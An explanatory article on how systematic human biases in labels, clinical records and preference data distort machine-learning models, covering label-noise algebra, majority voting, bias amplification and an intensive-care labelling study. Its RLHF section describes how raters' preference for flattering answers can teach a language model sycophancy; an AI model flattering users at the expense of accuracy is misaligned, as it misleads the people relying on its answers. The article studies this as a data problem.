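# How human behavioural biases in training data distort what machine-learning models learn

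## What counts as a behavioural bias in training data?

People produce much of the data that machine-learning models learn from. Radiologists mark scans as clear or suspicious, hospital files record which tests doctors ordered, video platforms log what viewers clicked on, and companies that build chatbots pay raters to pick the better of two answers. Some of the mistakes these people make are random, but others run in one direction, as when doctors would rather act than wait or readers prefer articles they already agree with. A model learns about the facts only through these records, so a bias that many people share can become a systematic error in the model.

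A behavioural bias is a predictable tendency in human judgement or choice, as opposed to random error. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020), a survey of the field, shows that the word "bias" has several other uses there. One of the oldest is inductive bias, the preference for some patterns over others that every learning method needs to do more than memorise its examples. Journalists mostly use the word to mean unfair treatment of social groups. Neither meaning covers the behavioural bias of a doctor who orders too many scans for every patient alike.

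### Labels and the true target

In supervised learning a program receives many examples, each with a set of features and a label. For a patient the features might be age, temperature and blood results, and the label a doctor's verdict: 1 for "needs treatment", 0 for "does not". Training searches for a function f that gets from the features to the labels with as little error as possible. A common measure of error, which Hellström and colleagues give, is the sum over all examples of

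(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where xᵢ stands for the features of example i and yᵢ for its label.

That sum does not include whether the patient was actually ill. The patient's need for treatment is the true target, meaning what the developers want the model to learn, and yᵢ is only what somebody recorded about it. This is easy to miss because "label" and "target variable" are often both used for y. The label is further removed from the true target when it is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the target, as when a developer who wants to predict illness uses whether a doctor ordered a test. Epidemiologists call it observer bias when the value an observer reports differs systematically from the true one. Such measurement errors rarely came up in the machine-learning literature that Hellström and colleagues reviewed.

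### Random error and lean

Suppose that two doctors label the same 200 patients, of whom 100 need treatment and 100 do not. Both doctors make 20 mistakes.

| | Dr Moss | Dr Lind |
|---|---|---|
| Labels "treat" on patients who do not need it | 10 | 19 |
| Labels "do not treat" on patients who need it | 10 | 1 |
| Total mistakes | 20 | 20 |
| Patients with the label "treat" | 100 | 118 |

Each doctor is right 90 per cent of the time, so a developer who checked only accuracy would see no difference between them. Moss errs in both directions, and in this group his mistakes cancel out, leaving the total number of patients labelled as needing treatment unchanged. Nearly all of Lind's mistakes are labelling patients as needing treatment when they don't. Two rates describe a labeller better than accuracy does: the false-alarm rate (a), the chance that a true "no" is labelled "yes", and the miss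 rate (m), the chance that a true "yes" is labelled "no". Moss has 10 per cent for both, while Lind has a = 19 per cent and m = 1 per cent. Her imbalance can move the point at which a model trained on her labels starts to recommend treatment.

Whether Lind is the worse doctor depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed illness does ten times the harm of a needless treatment, her errors add up to 29 units of harm and Moss's to 110. At that ratio, a doctor ought to treat as soon as the chance of illness passes 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent, because above that point waiting has a higher expected harm than treating. If the ratio is reversed, so that the treatment is dangerous and the illness mild, Lind's total rises to 191 while Moss's stays at 110.

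A lean is therefore an error only relative to a stated goal, and the doctor's goal may differ from the developer's. Lind's verdicts could be excellent decisions but poor measurements of illness, because by "treat" she may mean that the risk is too high to ignore. If a developer takes "treat" to mean that the patient is ill, the trained model will overstate how much illness there is.

### Action bias

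Action bias is a tendency to intervene when waiting would be as good or better. In medicine it is usually called commission bias. Red Whale's *Bias in healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinicians, gives the example of ordering imaging or starting a drug "just in case" when there is little reason to suspect disease.

For the best-known study of action bias, *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers*, Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007) searched television archives for penalty kicks in top leagues and championships. The ball reaches the goal in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper has to jump left, jump right or stay in the centre before he can clearly see where the ball is going. Three judges independently coded the direction of each kick and jump. In the 286 kicks kept for analysis, goalkeepers stayed in the centre only 6.3 per cent of the time. Yet they stopped 33.3 per cent of kicks when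 they stayed, against 14.2 per cent when they jumped left and 12.6 per cent when they jumped right.

Bar-Eli and colleagues drew on norm theory to explain why goalkeepers jump. The theory holds that a bad outcome feels worse when it follows unusual behaviour. Of the 32 leading Israeli goalkeepers they surveyed, 25 considered jumping more normal than staying. Their evidence on regret is weaker. Fifteen goalkeepers gave the maximum score for feeling bad whether they jumped or stayed. Another 15 rated the two differently, of whom 11 expected to feel worse after staying and 4 after jumping.

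The 33.3 per cent save rate for goalkeepers who stayed in the centre is fragile because it comes from six saves in 18 kicks. Ten of those 18 kicks also went to the centre, compared with only 28.7 per cent of all kicks. In a rough correction based on the study's table, a goalkeeper who always stayed would stop about 17 per cent of the overall mix of shots, compared with 12 per cent for always jumping left and 11 per cent for always jumping right. Staying in the centre is still the best option, but by a much smaller margin than in the uncorrected figures.

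That calculation also assumes that kickers would go on shooting as before. Bar-Eli and colleagues conceded that if goalkeepers always stayed, kickers would aim for the sides and the advantage would disappear. *Should I stay or should I go?* (2009) centres its criticism on this point. It treats the penalty as a game between two players who anticipate each other, adds 1,043 kicks from the German Bundesliga to the earlier data, and finds that goalkeepers' choices are on average very close to optimal. More recently, Singh and Mukherjee (2026), in *Replication: No action 'Bias' among elite soccer goalkeepers during penalty kicks*, also concluded that jumping is not a sub-optimal choice. The entry on the goalkeeper study in the FLoRA Replication Atlas, part of an online register of replications, classes that result as "statistically successful but flawed", which suggests that the numbers held up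 better than their interpretation. The goalkeepers therefore illustrate the concept better than they prove it, because jumping that looks like a bias when judged by the recorded kicks looks like sound play once kickers can adapt.

### Omission bias

Omission bias is a tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 undergraduates about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it completely but can have fatal side effects. The students named the highest death rate from side effects at which the government should still make the vaccine compulsory. The vaccine saves lives on balance at any rate up to 9 in 10,000. But 23 per cent of the students would tolerate no vaccine deaths at all, 57 per cent gave a figure between 1 and 8, and only 9 per cent gave 9 or above. In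 another version, the vaccine killed only children who would have died of the disease anyway, and 47 per cent accepted the maximum.

Some students raised political objections to the question about compulsion. In a second experiment, which mainly tested how missing information about risk affects such choices, Ritov and Baron asked 28 students about both a compulsory law and vaccinating a child of their own, and excluded four who had misunderstood the task. On average, the rest would vaccinate their own child up to a death rate of about 5.5 in 10,000 if the deaths came from side effects, and up to about 7.1 in 10,000 if they came from flu that the vaccine had failed to prevent. At any given death rate, a vaccinated child faces the same risk in both versions, so the difference must come from how people regard a death that their own action caused.

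How common the bias is remains unclear. According to the study's introduction, most subjects showed no bias, which is hard to reconcile with the 80 per cent who stopped short of 9 in the first experiment. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, challenged the standard reading of such studies. Ritov and Baron themselves noted that people in positions of responsibility can be biased towards action instead. Doctors hold such positions, yet Red Whale lists omission bias among clinicians too, giving the example of a doctor who delays stronger treatment for fear of side effects while the patient gets worse. Knowing that doctors wrote a set of medical labels is therefore not enough to tell which way the labels are biased, so the direction has to be measured.

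### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is a tendency to seek, favour and believe what fits one's existing view. The seeking part is called selective exposure. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* reports that a 2009 meta-analysis found 91 studies that tested for selective exposure after people had made a choice.

Knobloch-Westerwick and Meng ran an experiment that collected data much like a news site's. Participants browsed an online opinion forum with two opposing articles on each of four issues, while software recorded which articles they selected and how long they read them. Participants spent 36 per cent more time reading articles that agreed with their own attitudes, regardless of the issue. But those with a strong interest in politics or a strong party preference were more likely than others to open an article from the opposing side.

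In an eye-tracking experiment on news that readers had little stake in, however, Tian, Zhou and colleagues found that agreement with a post was not the main influence on what they read. Participants tended instead to keep to a small number of posts from one perspective. Both experiments also concern exposure, which is only part of the definition. Reading time cannot show whether a reader believed the article. The clinical version of the bias also involves belief. In Red Whale's example, a doctor keeps treating an infection and discounts the test results that point to something else.

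### How people enter the data

Developers sometimes pay people to label training examples. A radiologist hired to mark tumours on stored scans knows that the marks will train a model, and the developers can write instructions, give the same scan to several radiologists, or hire different ones. Hellström and colleagues call the distortions that arise from this labelling "annotator bias".

Developers also train models on decisions that people made for other purposes, such as old loan approvals, prescriptions and test orders. Hellström and colleagues class the distortions in these records as historical bias, separate from annotator bias, and this distinction is useful for behavioural bias too. A doctor's decision to order a test reflects her judgement about the patient, but also other pressures, such as a full waiting room and perhaps the fear of a lawsuit. She isn't trying to tell a future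 model who is ill, and instructions to annotators can't change her decision afterwards.

The last way behavioural bias enters training data is through people's reactions to content or to a model's outputs. These reactions include clicks, viewing time and session length, together known as engagement, as well as a chatbot user's thumbs-up and a rater's choice between two answers. Recommender systems have commonly relied on the disputed revealed-preference assumption, that what people choose shows what they want. A further complication is that people can react only to what a system has shown them.

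### Preference data, reward models and RLHF

Language models learn from people's reactions through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF starts with a model that can already write fluent text. Raters see a prompt with two possible outputs and choose the one they think is better. These choices are called preference data. Training requires scoring far more outputs than raters could judge, so developers use the preference data to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any output.

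Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is

P(A chosen over B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at z = 0. The number β is the rationality parameter, and it sets how reliably a person picks the option with the higher reward. With β = 0 the rater tosses a coin. With β = 1 and a reward gap of one point, the rater picks the better output 73 per cent of the time, and with β = 5 more than 99 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the choices that raters actually made become as probable as possible under the formula. Developers often fix β at 1, because doubling β and halving every reward would give exactly the same probabilities.

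In the last step the language model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards a high value of

average r(output) − τ × KL(trained model, starting model).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Its weight τ, the KL strength, determines how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model.

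The choice formula accounts for random error but not for systematic bias. Lowering β makes a rater's choices more random, but the formula still predicts an even split between two outputs with equal reward. Suppose raters shown two equally accurate answers pick the more flattering one 73 per cent of the time. With β fixed at 1, the reward model can fit those choices only by scoring the flattering answer one point higher. It then rewards flattery, and the language model can learn sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. This fits what Hellström and colleagues call inherited bias, in which the skewed output of one learned system becomes training input for another. A larger τ limits how much flattery the language model learns, but it limits everything else the model learns from the raters by the same amount.

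## Why does more data not remove a behavioural bias?

As records accumulate, random mistakes like Dr Moss's cancel out, but mistakes that mostly run in one direction do not. A model that fits the records closely therefore reproduces the bias closely too. For labels with two values, such as "treat" and "do not treat", we can use a few lines of algebra to calculate how far the bias shifts the model's decisions.

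### How far the treatment threshold moves

Write η(x), with the Greek letter eta, for the true chance that a patient with features x needs treatment. A "treat" label can come about in two ways. Either the patient needs treatment and the doctor does not miss it, which has the chance (1 − m)η(x), or the patient does not need it and the doctor raises a false alarm, which has the chance a(1 − η(x)). Adding the two gives

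chance of a "treat" label = a + (1 − a − m)η(x).

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) derived this for error rates that are the same for every case, and *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) extended it to rates that vary. The sum a + m has to stay below 1, because at 1, patients who need treatment and patients who don't would get the label equally often, and the records would contain no information about need.

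Given enough records, a flexible model estimates the chance of the label accurately. A standard classifier then recommends treatment when that chance is above one half, which happens whenever

η(x) > (½ − a) / (1 − a − m).

Suppose doctors with an action bias have a false-alarm rate of 30 per cent and a miss rate of 5 per cent. The cut-off for treatment is then 0.20/0.65, or about 31 per cent. The developer wanted a model that selects patients for treatment if they are more likely than not to need it, but this one also selects patients with a one-in-three chance. The lower cut-off would be right if a missed illness did 2.25 times as much harm as a needless treatment, but nobody chose that ratio.

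The number of records does not appear in the formula. The model should not recommend treatment for patients with a true chance of 40 per cent, but the doctors label 56 per cent of them "treat". With only 100 such patients in the training data, the share of "treat" labels would fall below half about one time in ten, and the model would get these patients right by luck. With 10,000, the share would nearly always lie between 55 and 57 per cent, and the model would practically never get them right.

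Dr Lind's false-alarm rate of 19 per cent and miss rate of 1 per cent put the cut, the chance of illness above which the model treats a patient, at 39 per cent. Doctors with an omission bias raise the cut, for example to 69 per cent if their false-alarm rate is 5 per cent and their miss rate is 30 per cent. Once the false-alarm rate reaches 50 per cent, the cut falls to zero and the model treats everyone with any chance of illness.

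### Equal error rates

If both error rates equal e, the threshold becomes (½ − e)/(1 − 2e), which is one half for any e below one half. Dr Moss's error rates are both 10 per cent, so they do not move the threshold. Menon and colleagues prove that the threshold stays at one half even if e differs between patients, as long as the two rates are equal for each patient.

They also give an upper bound on the harm such errors can do. A classifier's excess error is its error rate minus that of the best possible classifier. Measured against the truth, this excess is at most 1/(1 − 2e) times the excess measured against the recorded labels, where e is the highest labelling error rate for any patient. At e = 0.40 the multiplier is 5. With a suitable learning method, more records shrink the excess on the recorded labels towards zero, so the excess against the truth also shrinks towards zero. Labelling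 errors that do not favour either label therefore slow learning, but a developer can compensate with more data.

Only the cut at one half has this protection. If missing an illness is ten times as harmful as treating a healthy patient, the right cut is a 9 per cent chance of illness. A developer who applied that cut to a model trained on Moss's labels would treat everyone, because Moss's false alarms give every patient at least a 10 per cent chance of a "treat" label. The developer would need a cut of about 17 per cent on the label, and could work that out only by knowing Moss's error rate.

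### What the records still contain

When the error rates are constant, the chance of a "treat" label rises steadily with the true chance of need, so a model trained on biased labels can still rank patients correctly by need. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on telling types of particle apart, likewise states that with constant error rates, only the decision threshold can't be learned from the noisy labels. A hospital with 50 beds could use the ranking as it stands to choose the 50 patients in most need.

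A hospital needs the threshold to decide whom to treat, but it cannot work out the threshold from its records. Suppose 40 per cent of patients in one group and 60 per cent in another are labelled "treat". If the doctors make no mistakes, the true chances that a patient needs treatment are 40 and 60 per cent, and the hospital should treat the second group. If the doctors have the error rates used above, 30 and 5 per cent, the true chances are about 15 and 46 per cent, and it should treat neither. More records would make the 40 and 60 per cent figures more precise, but would not show which explanation is right. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) states the general result in its title ("Bayes classifier" means the best possible classifier). Developers who know the error rates can correct the training loss for them, as Natarajan and colleagues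 showed.

### Errors that depend on the case

Doctors probably overreact to some patients more than others. Suppose their false-alarm rate is 10 per cent for most complaints but 50 per cent for chest pain, which alarms them. Suppose also that their miss rate is always 5 per cent, and that 20 per cent of patients need treatment, whether or not they have chest pain. Doctors will then label 27 per cent of the patients without chest pain "treat", and 59 per cent of those with it. A model trained on these labels recommends treatment for every patient with chest pain.

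Suppose instead that the doctors are equally calm about every patient, and that 58 per cent of patients with chest pain really do need treatment. The labels come out the same, at 27 and 59 per cent. The records would be identical whether doctors overreact to chest pain or patients with chest pain really do need treatment more often, so no model can tell which is true from the records alone.

If the doctors do overreact, the ranking fails as well. A patient without chest pain whose true chance is 50 per cent has a 52.5 per cent chance of getting the label, and so ranks below a patient with chest pain whose true chance is 20 per cent. Menon and colleagues give conditions under which the ranking stays correct. The main one is that errors are most common in borderline cases and become rarer as the right answer becomes clearer, which they consider a reasonable model of human annotation. It is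 reasonable for tired or hurried annotators, but a bias triggered by a particular symptom need not follow that pattern.

Im and Grigas (2023) show in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that when error rates vary with the case in unknown ways, a method that uses only noisy labels, however many it has, cannot guarantee an excess error below a level proportional to the average error rate. Ordinary training already achieves the best guarantee available, so a cleverer algorithm would not improve it. A better guarantee requires some clean labels or strong assumptions about how the errors arise. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, reports a statistical test which found that label errors in Clothing1M, a popular real-world dataset, do depend on the example.

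### Why voting fails

Developers often collect several labels for each example and keep the majority's choice. The mathematical argument for this goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out his theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance of a correct majority rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

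On cases where annotators share a strong enough bias, each of them is more likely to be wrong than right, and the theorem runs in reverse. Suppose that each of 11 independent annotators is wrong with chance 0.6 on some type of case. The majority is wrong if at least six of them are, which has the chance

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 11, ≈ 0.75,

where C(11, k) counts the ways to pick k annotators out of 11. One annotator would have been wrong 60 per cent of the time, 11 are wrong 75 per cent of the time, and 101 would be wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

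A developer could easily miss this, because voting improves the dataset as a whole. Suppose this type of case makes up a fifth of the dataset and annotators are wrong 20 per cent of the time on the rest. Voting among 11 annotators cuts the error rate on the ordinary cases from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent. Overall accuracy rises from 72 to 84 per cent, while the labels on the biased fifth get worse.

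The calculation assumes that the annotators judge independently, which is optimistic. *Jury Theorems* (a different text from the encyclopedia entry of the same title) calls the independence assumption highly problematic even for voters who never communicate. Annotators who learned from the same textbook, or who see the same misleading detail in a scan, will tend to make the same mistakes.

Several labels per case contain more information than the majority answer alone, because the pattern of disagreement helps to reveal the error rates. According to *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023), 2C − 1 labels per case are enough to identify the true labels under its statistical model, where C is the number of possible answers, or three labels for a yes-or-no question. But if labellers consistently split 60:40 on one type of case, the labels look the same whether the majority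 or the minority is right, and settling it requires outside knowledge.

### How a model can exaggerate a bias

A model can enlarge the bias in its labels as well as copy it. Suppose that 100 patients have identical features and that doctors labelled 60 of them "treat". A model that outputs the most likely label will output "treat" for all 100 and agree with the records 60 per cent of the time. If it reproduced the doctors' 60:40 split at random, it would agree only 52 per cent of the time on average. Training for accuracy therefore favours the model that outputs "treat" for every patient, even though the doctors did so for only 60 per cent.

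The effect depends on how well the features separate the cases. If some measurement distinguished the 60 patients from the 40, the model could use it and the split would stay at 60:40. Leino, Fredrikson and colleagues (2018) show in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* that when the data separate poorly, even the best possible classifier can predict one label nearly always, although that label was only slightly more common in training. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) planted artificial biases in a simple image-classification task for *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. The strength of the amplification was correlated with the model's accuracy, capacity and overconfidence and with the amount of training data, and it varied greatly during training.

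A model that reported "60 per cent" instead of "treat" would keep the bias at its original size, not reduce it. Choosing the most likely label is one way to amplify a bias. Training a language model to maximise a reward is another, because it can exaggerate a small preference among raters.

### An experiment with sad and happy faces

In hospital data nobody knows the true answers, which makes amplification hard to measure. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) used a task with answers known in advance. Fifty people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The faces came from a series of 50 images that morphed from fully sad to fully happy. Each array had a counterpart with the opposite balance, so in exactly half of the arrays the faces were more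 sad on average.

The participants answered "more sad" 53.08 per cent of the time. The bias was largest in the first block of trials, at 56.72 per cent, and fell to 51.87 per cent afterwards. Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network for image recognition on all 5,000 judgements and tested it on 300 new arrays, half of them sad. The network classified 65.33 per cent of the new arrays as more sad.

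To find out why, they trained the network on other sets of labels.

| Training labels | Excess of "more sad" in the labels | Excess in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct labels with 3 per cent switched | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' judgements | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random labels with a slight lean | 3 points | 50 points |

The random labels were unrelated to the faces, so the network could do no better than always pick the more common label, and it called every array sad. This is the same effect that turns a 60:40 split into 100:0, but here the split started at 53:47. The correct labels with a few switched were equally biased towards sad but had little noise, and the network did not amplify that bias.

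The participants' judgements fall in between, and the reason for their amplification is less clear. Participants were right 63 per cent of the time, which together with the 53 per cent implies that they called about 40 per cent of the happy arrays sad and about 34 per cent of the sad arrays happy. If those rates had applied to every array, "more happy" would still have been the most likely label for each happy array, and a perfect learner would not have favoured either answer. Either the bias was stronger on arrays close to the midpoint, or 5,000 noisy judgements were too few for the network to tell the arrays apart, so it defaulted to the more common answer. More data would have reduced the amplification if the cause was too few judgements, but it would not reduce a bias that varies with the case.

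Glickman and Sharot next tested how the network affected people's judgements. Fifty new participants first judged arrays alone and said "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. They then judged 300 more, and after each judgement they saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the network disagreed, they switched 32.72 per cent of the time. More importantly, the share of "more sad" among their initial answers, which they gave before seeing the network's, rose to 56.3 per cent on average and reached 61.44 per cent in the last block, so people had taken on the bias.

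Glickman and Sharot used three control groups of 50 people to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of believing that they came from an AI. To test the effect of human answers, they showed another 50 people the original judgements and then asked them to judge new arrays. These people said "more sad" 54.8 per cent of the time, not significantly more than the people they had learned from.

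| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Rise in "more sad" over baseline | Switched when the answers disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| Network | Human | 3.9 points | 17% |
| Humans | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| Humans | Human | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11% |

Both the network's stronger bias and the AI label mattered. The label had the larger effect on whether people gave way in the moment.

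A second experiment compared a bias with random error directly. In it, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots was travelling to the right. One simulated algorithm overstated the share by about 25 points on average, and another made random errors of the same average size. The biased algorithm raised people's own estimates by about 2 points, while the one with random errors produced no significant shift. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal.

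In a third experiment, participants picked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men made up 85 per cent of those pictures. Participants chose white men 32 per cent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38 per cent afterwards, while a control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

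None of these experiments tested the full feedback loop. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the judgements of people whom the first had biased, so the "snowball effect" in their abstract is an inference from two separate steps. Recommender systems, which learn from clicks on items they selected themselves, go through both steps continually.

### Evidence since 2024

No independent team appears to have repeated the whole chain from human judgements to network to new users, but later experiments support its second half. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments in which 782 people chose character traits to fit strangers' faces. Advice that matched gender stereotypes increased stereotyping above each group's starting level, and advice that contradicted them reversed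 it. The second experiment repeated the main comparison with people from a different recruitment panel.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, had participants classify tissue samples for an invented disease with help from a simulated AI that made systematic errors. Participants took on the AI's bias, though less so when a warning stressed the risk of error. Even with the warning, they made more mistakes than people who worked without help. Whether the AI was biased towards false alarms or misses made no significant difference. In both sets of experiments, the researchers controlled the bias in the advice, so the results provide no evidence on how a model acquires or enlarges a bias from its training labels.

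Collins (2025), in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, criticises this literature more broadly for small samples and little preregistration, and says that fewer than 10 per cent of the papers he had read had open data. Glickman and Sharot published their data, but their groups of 50 are small, and independent replication would be more useful than another variation on the task.

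The evidence that language models amplify human biases comes mostly from comparing their answers with people's. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that GPT-4o and other models showed a larger bias than human participants when judging competence from faces. The bias also appeared on nine-point rating scales, so a forced choice between two answers cannot fully explain it. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that such exaggeration is typical, and that models also develop some biases absent from their training data, such as a preference for text written by language models. If so, models would have some biases even if their training data had none.

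*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts more weight on inheritance. It finds a correlation of 0.87 across question categories between the forecasting errors of language models and those of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release, when the models could not yet have influenced the humans. The figure is uncertain because it rests on only five categories. If models do inherit human biases, a person who consults one may mistake a repetition of their own bias for a second opinion. The same problem applies to the 11 annotators. A model trained to give the most likely label would be wrong on every case of the type they tend to get wrong. If it replaced one of them, the majority would be wrong on 83 per cent of those cases instead of 75.

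## Do models trained on one clinician's labels inherit that clinician's leanings?

Models pick up some of the habits of the clinician who labelled their training data, though researchers have rarely traced those habits to a particular bias. In the closest test, from intensive care, one team trained a separate model on each of 11 doctors' judgements of the same patients.

### Eleven consultants grade the same patients

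*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) used grades from 11 consultants (senior doctors) at the Queen Elizabeth University Hospital in Glasgow. Each consultant graded the same 60 hourly patient records, drawn at random from about 80,000. Each record contained six numbers: the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline (drugs that support a failing circulation), the oxygen concentration in the air the patient was breathing, blood oxygen saturation, blood pressure and heart rate. The grades ran from A, for a relatively stable patient, to E, for severe cardiovascular instability.

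The researchers trained a separate random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict each consultant's grades. They ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from Bern University Hospital in Switzerland. Half the records came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died there. The researchers counted an A as a prediction of discharge, an E as a prediction of death, and B, C and D as neither.

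The study measures agreement with κ (kappa), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Cohen's κ measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, and Fleiss' κ extends the idea to a group. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. If two doctors each call 80 per cent of patients stable, they would agree on 68 per cent of patients by chance. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, they are 16 percentage points above chance out of a possible 32, so κ is 0.5.

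| Who graded which records | Measure | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants, 60 Glasgow records | Fleiss | 0.383 |
| Models, all Bern records | Mean of Cohen's κ over all pairs | 0.255 |
| Models, all Bern records | Fleiss | 0.236 |
| Models, patients discharged alive | Fleiss | 0.174 |
| Models, patients who died | Fleiss | 0.267 |

The consultants agreed only moderately, and their models agreed even less. The best-matched pair of models had a κ of 0.48, and the worst-matched pair agreed no more often than chance. Three other learning methods gave similar results, so the disagreement was not specific to random forests. The small training sets also contributed to it, because each model learned from only 60 examples and a few careless grades could change its behaviour on thousands of new records.

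The models agreed less about discharge than about death. The gap remained in a second test, which gave simpler models five hourly readings per patient and averaged their grades. With a lenient conversion of grades into outcomes, Fleiss' κ was 0.294 for patients who left intensive care alive and 0.579 for those who died. Sylolypavan and colleagues caution that the results on death support only limited conclusions because the consultants rarely used grade E.

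### Readiness to discharge

Consultant 10's model correctly identified the fewest discharges, and the models of consultants 2 and 4 identified the most. This doesn't mean consultants 2 and 4 are good forecasters, because most of the models predicted outcomes poorly. Consultant 1's model, for example, correctly identified 337 of the 1,300 discharges and 229 of the 1,300 deaths.

The grades of consultants 2 and 8 show most clearly how a doctor's habits carry over to a model.

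| | Consultant 2 | Consultant 2's model | Consultant 8 | Consultant 8's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of records with grade C | 3.3% | 1.4% | 36.7% | 12.5% |
| Share of records with grade E | 10.0% | 11.2% | 1.7% | 1.5% |

Consultant 2 gave an E, the most severe grade, to six of the 60 Glasgow patients, and consultant 8 gave it to only one. On the same 2,600 Bern records, the model trained on consultant 2's grades gave an E more than seven times as often as the model trained on consultant 8's, so differences between patients cannot explain the gap. If a hospital trained its model on consultant 8's grades, the model would almost never give an E, even when half of the patients are about to die.

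The study did not establish that action bias caused these differences. The consultants graded how ill each patient was, and the researchers then treated an A as a discharge, so Consultant 10 never had to decide whether any of the 60 patients should leave. It is also unclear which bias a reluctance to discharge would indicate. Keeping a patient in intensive care prolongs treatment, which suggests action bias, but a doctor may also avoid discharging a patient for fear of causing harm, which suggests omission bias.

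The researchers also could not tell which consultants were wrong. The hospital had anonymised the Glasgow records, so they could not find out what happened to the patients. Consultant 10 may have been too cautious, or consultants 2 and 4 too relaxed. The consultants also graded each record only once, so the researchers could not measure how much of the difference between two consultants would disappear if both graded the records again.

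One way to test whether a model's bias comes from its labels is to remove the suspect labels and retrain the model. *High risk of political bias in black box emotion inference models* reports such a test outside medicine, on a model that infers emotion from text. Removing the training texts that mentioned politicians significantly reduced the model's political bias. The researchers had incomplete information about the annotators' own politics, but the test traced the bias to the training data, which the intensive-care study could not do.

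### Majority vote and learnability

When 11 sets of grades disagree, a developer would usually take the majority grade for each record and train a single model on the result. Sylolypavan and colleagues compared this with a vote limited to consultants whose grades were more "learnable". To measure this for each consultant, they split the 60 records into five parts, trained a model on four of them, predicted the consultant's grades on the fifth, and repeated the process until each part had served as the test. The score is in effect the share of grades that the model predicted correctly. Scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77, and the vote included only consultants who scored above 0.7.

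On the Bern records, the model trained on the full majority vote scored 0.254. The model trained on the selective vote scored 0.438, which was better than almost all of the single-consultant models.

The researchers attribute the weakness of the full vote to grades that were hard to learn, and the consultants' different priorities probably contributed. Oxygen concentration mattered most when consultant 2 gave an A, and noradrenaline mattered most when consultant 4 did. The majority vote of 11 consultants can therefore follow one rule for one patient and another for the next, and 60 examples are too few to learn such a mixture. This may be the opposite of the problem in the earlier voting calculation, where the majority went wrong because annotators shared a bias.

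Learnability measures consistency, not accuracy. A consultant who gave every patient an A would get a perfect score. A consultant who rated every patient one grade too severe would be at least as easy to learn from as one who rated every patient correctly. Consultants 2 and 8 both had highly learnable grades, yet the κ between their models was only 0.27. At least one must have been wrong about many patients, but we can't tell which from learnability alone.

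Learnability also did not reliably predict how well a consultant's model did in Bern. The correlation between the two was 0.51 in the main test. In the test with five hourly readings, it was 0.64 under a strict conversion of grades into outcomes and −0.51 under a lenient one. With 11 consultants, only the 0.64 correlation passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. Because the sign changed with the conversion in the second test, learnability is a poor guide to whose judgement to trust.

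The selective vote raised the score from 0.254 to 0.438, but a model that gave every patient an A would have scored 0.5, because the right answer was A for half of the Bern records and E for the other half. Consultants 2 and 4, whose models discharged patients most readily, were also among the most learnable. Part of the improvement may have come from giving more weight to their tendency to grade patients A, and not from better judgement.

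*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes training medical AI on the occasions when clinicians override its advice, with more weight given to clinicians whom the method rates as highly capable. It warns that if those clinicians share a bias, the weighting amplifies that bias, and the model adopts it faster than if every clinician counted equally.

Pooling experts' labels worked better in an earlier study of brain tissue. Wong, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning from multiple experts improves identification of amyloid neuropathologies*, had five neuropathology experts label the same 20,099 images for three kinds of amyloid deposit, a protein build-up associated with Alzheimer's disease. They trained networks on each expert's labels and on consensus labels, which counted a deposit as present if at least a set number of experts had marked it. Each single-expert network learned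 to mimic its expert, and agreement between these networks followed the same pattern as agreement between the experts. Even so, the consensus networks predicted the individual experts' labels better, on average, than the networks trained on those experts' labels.

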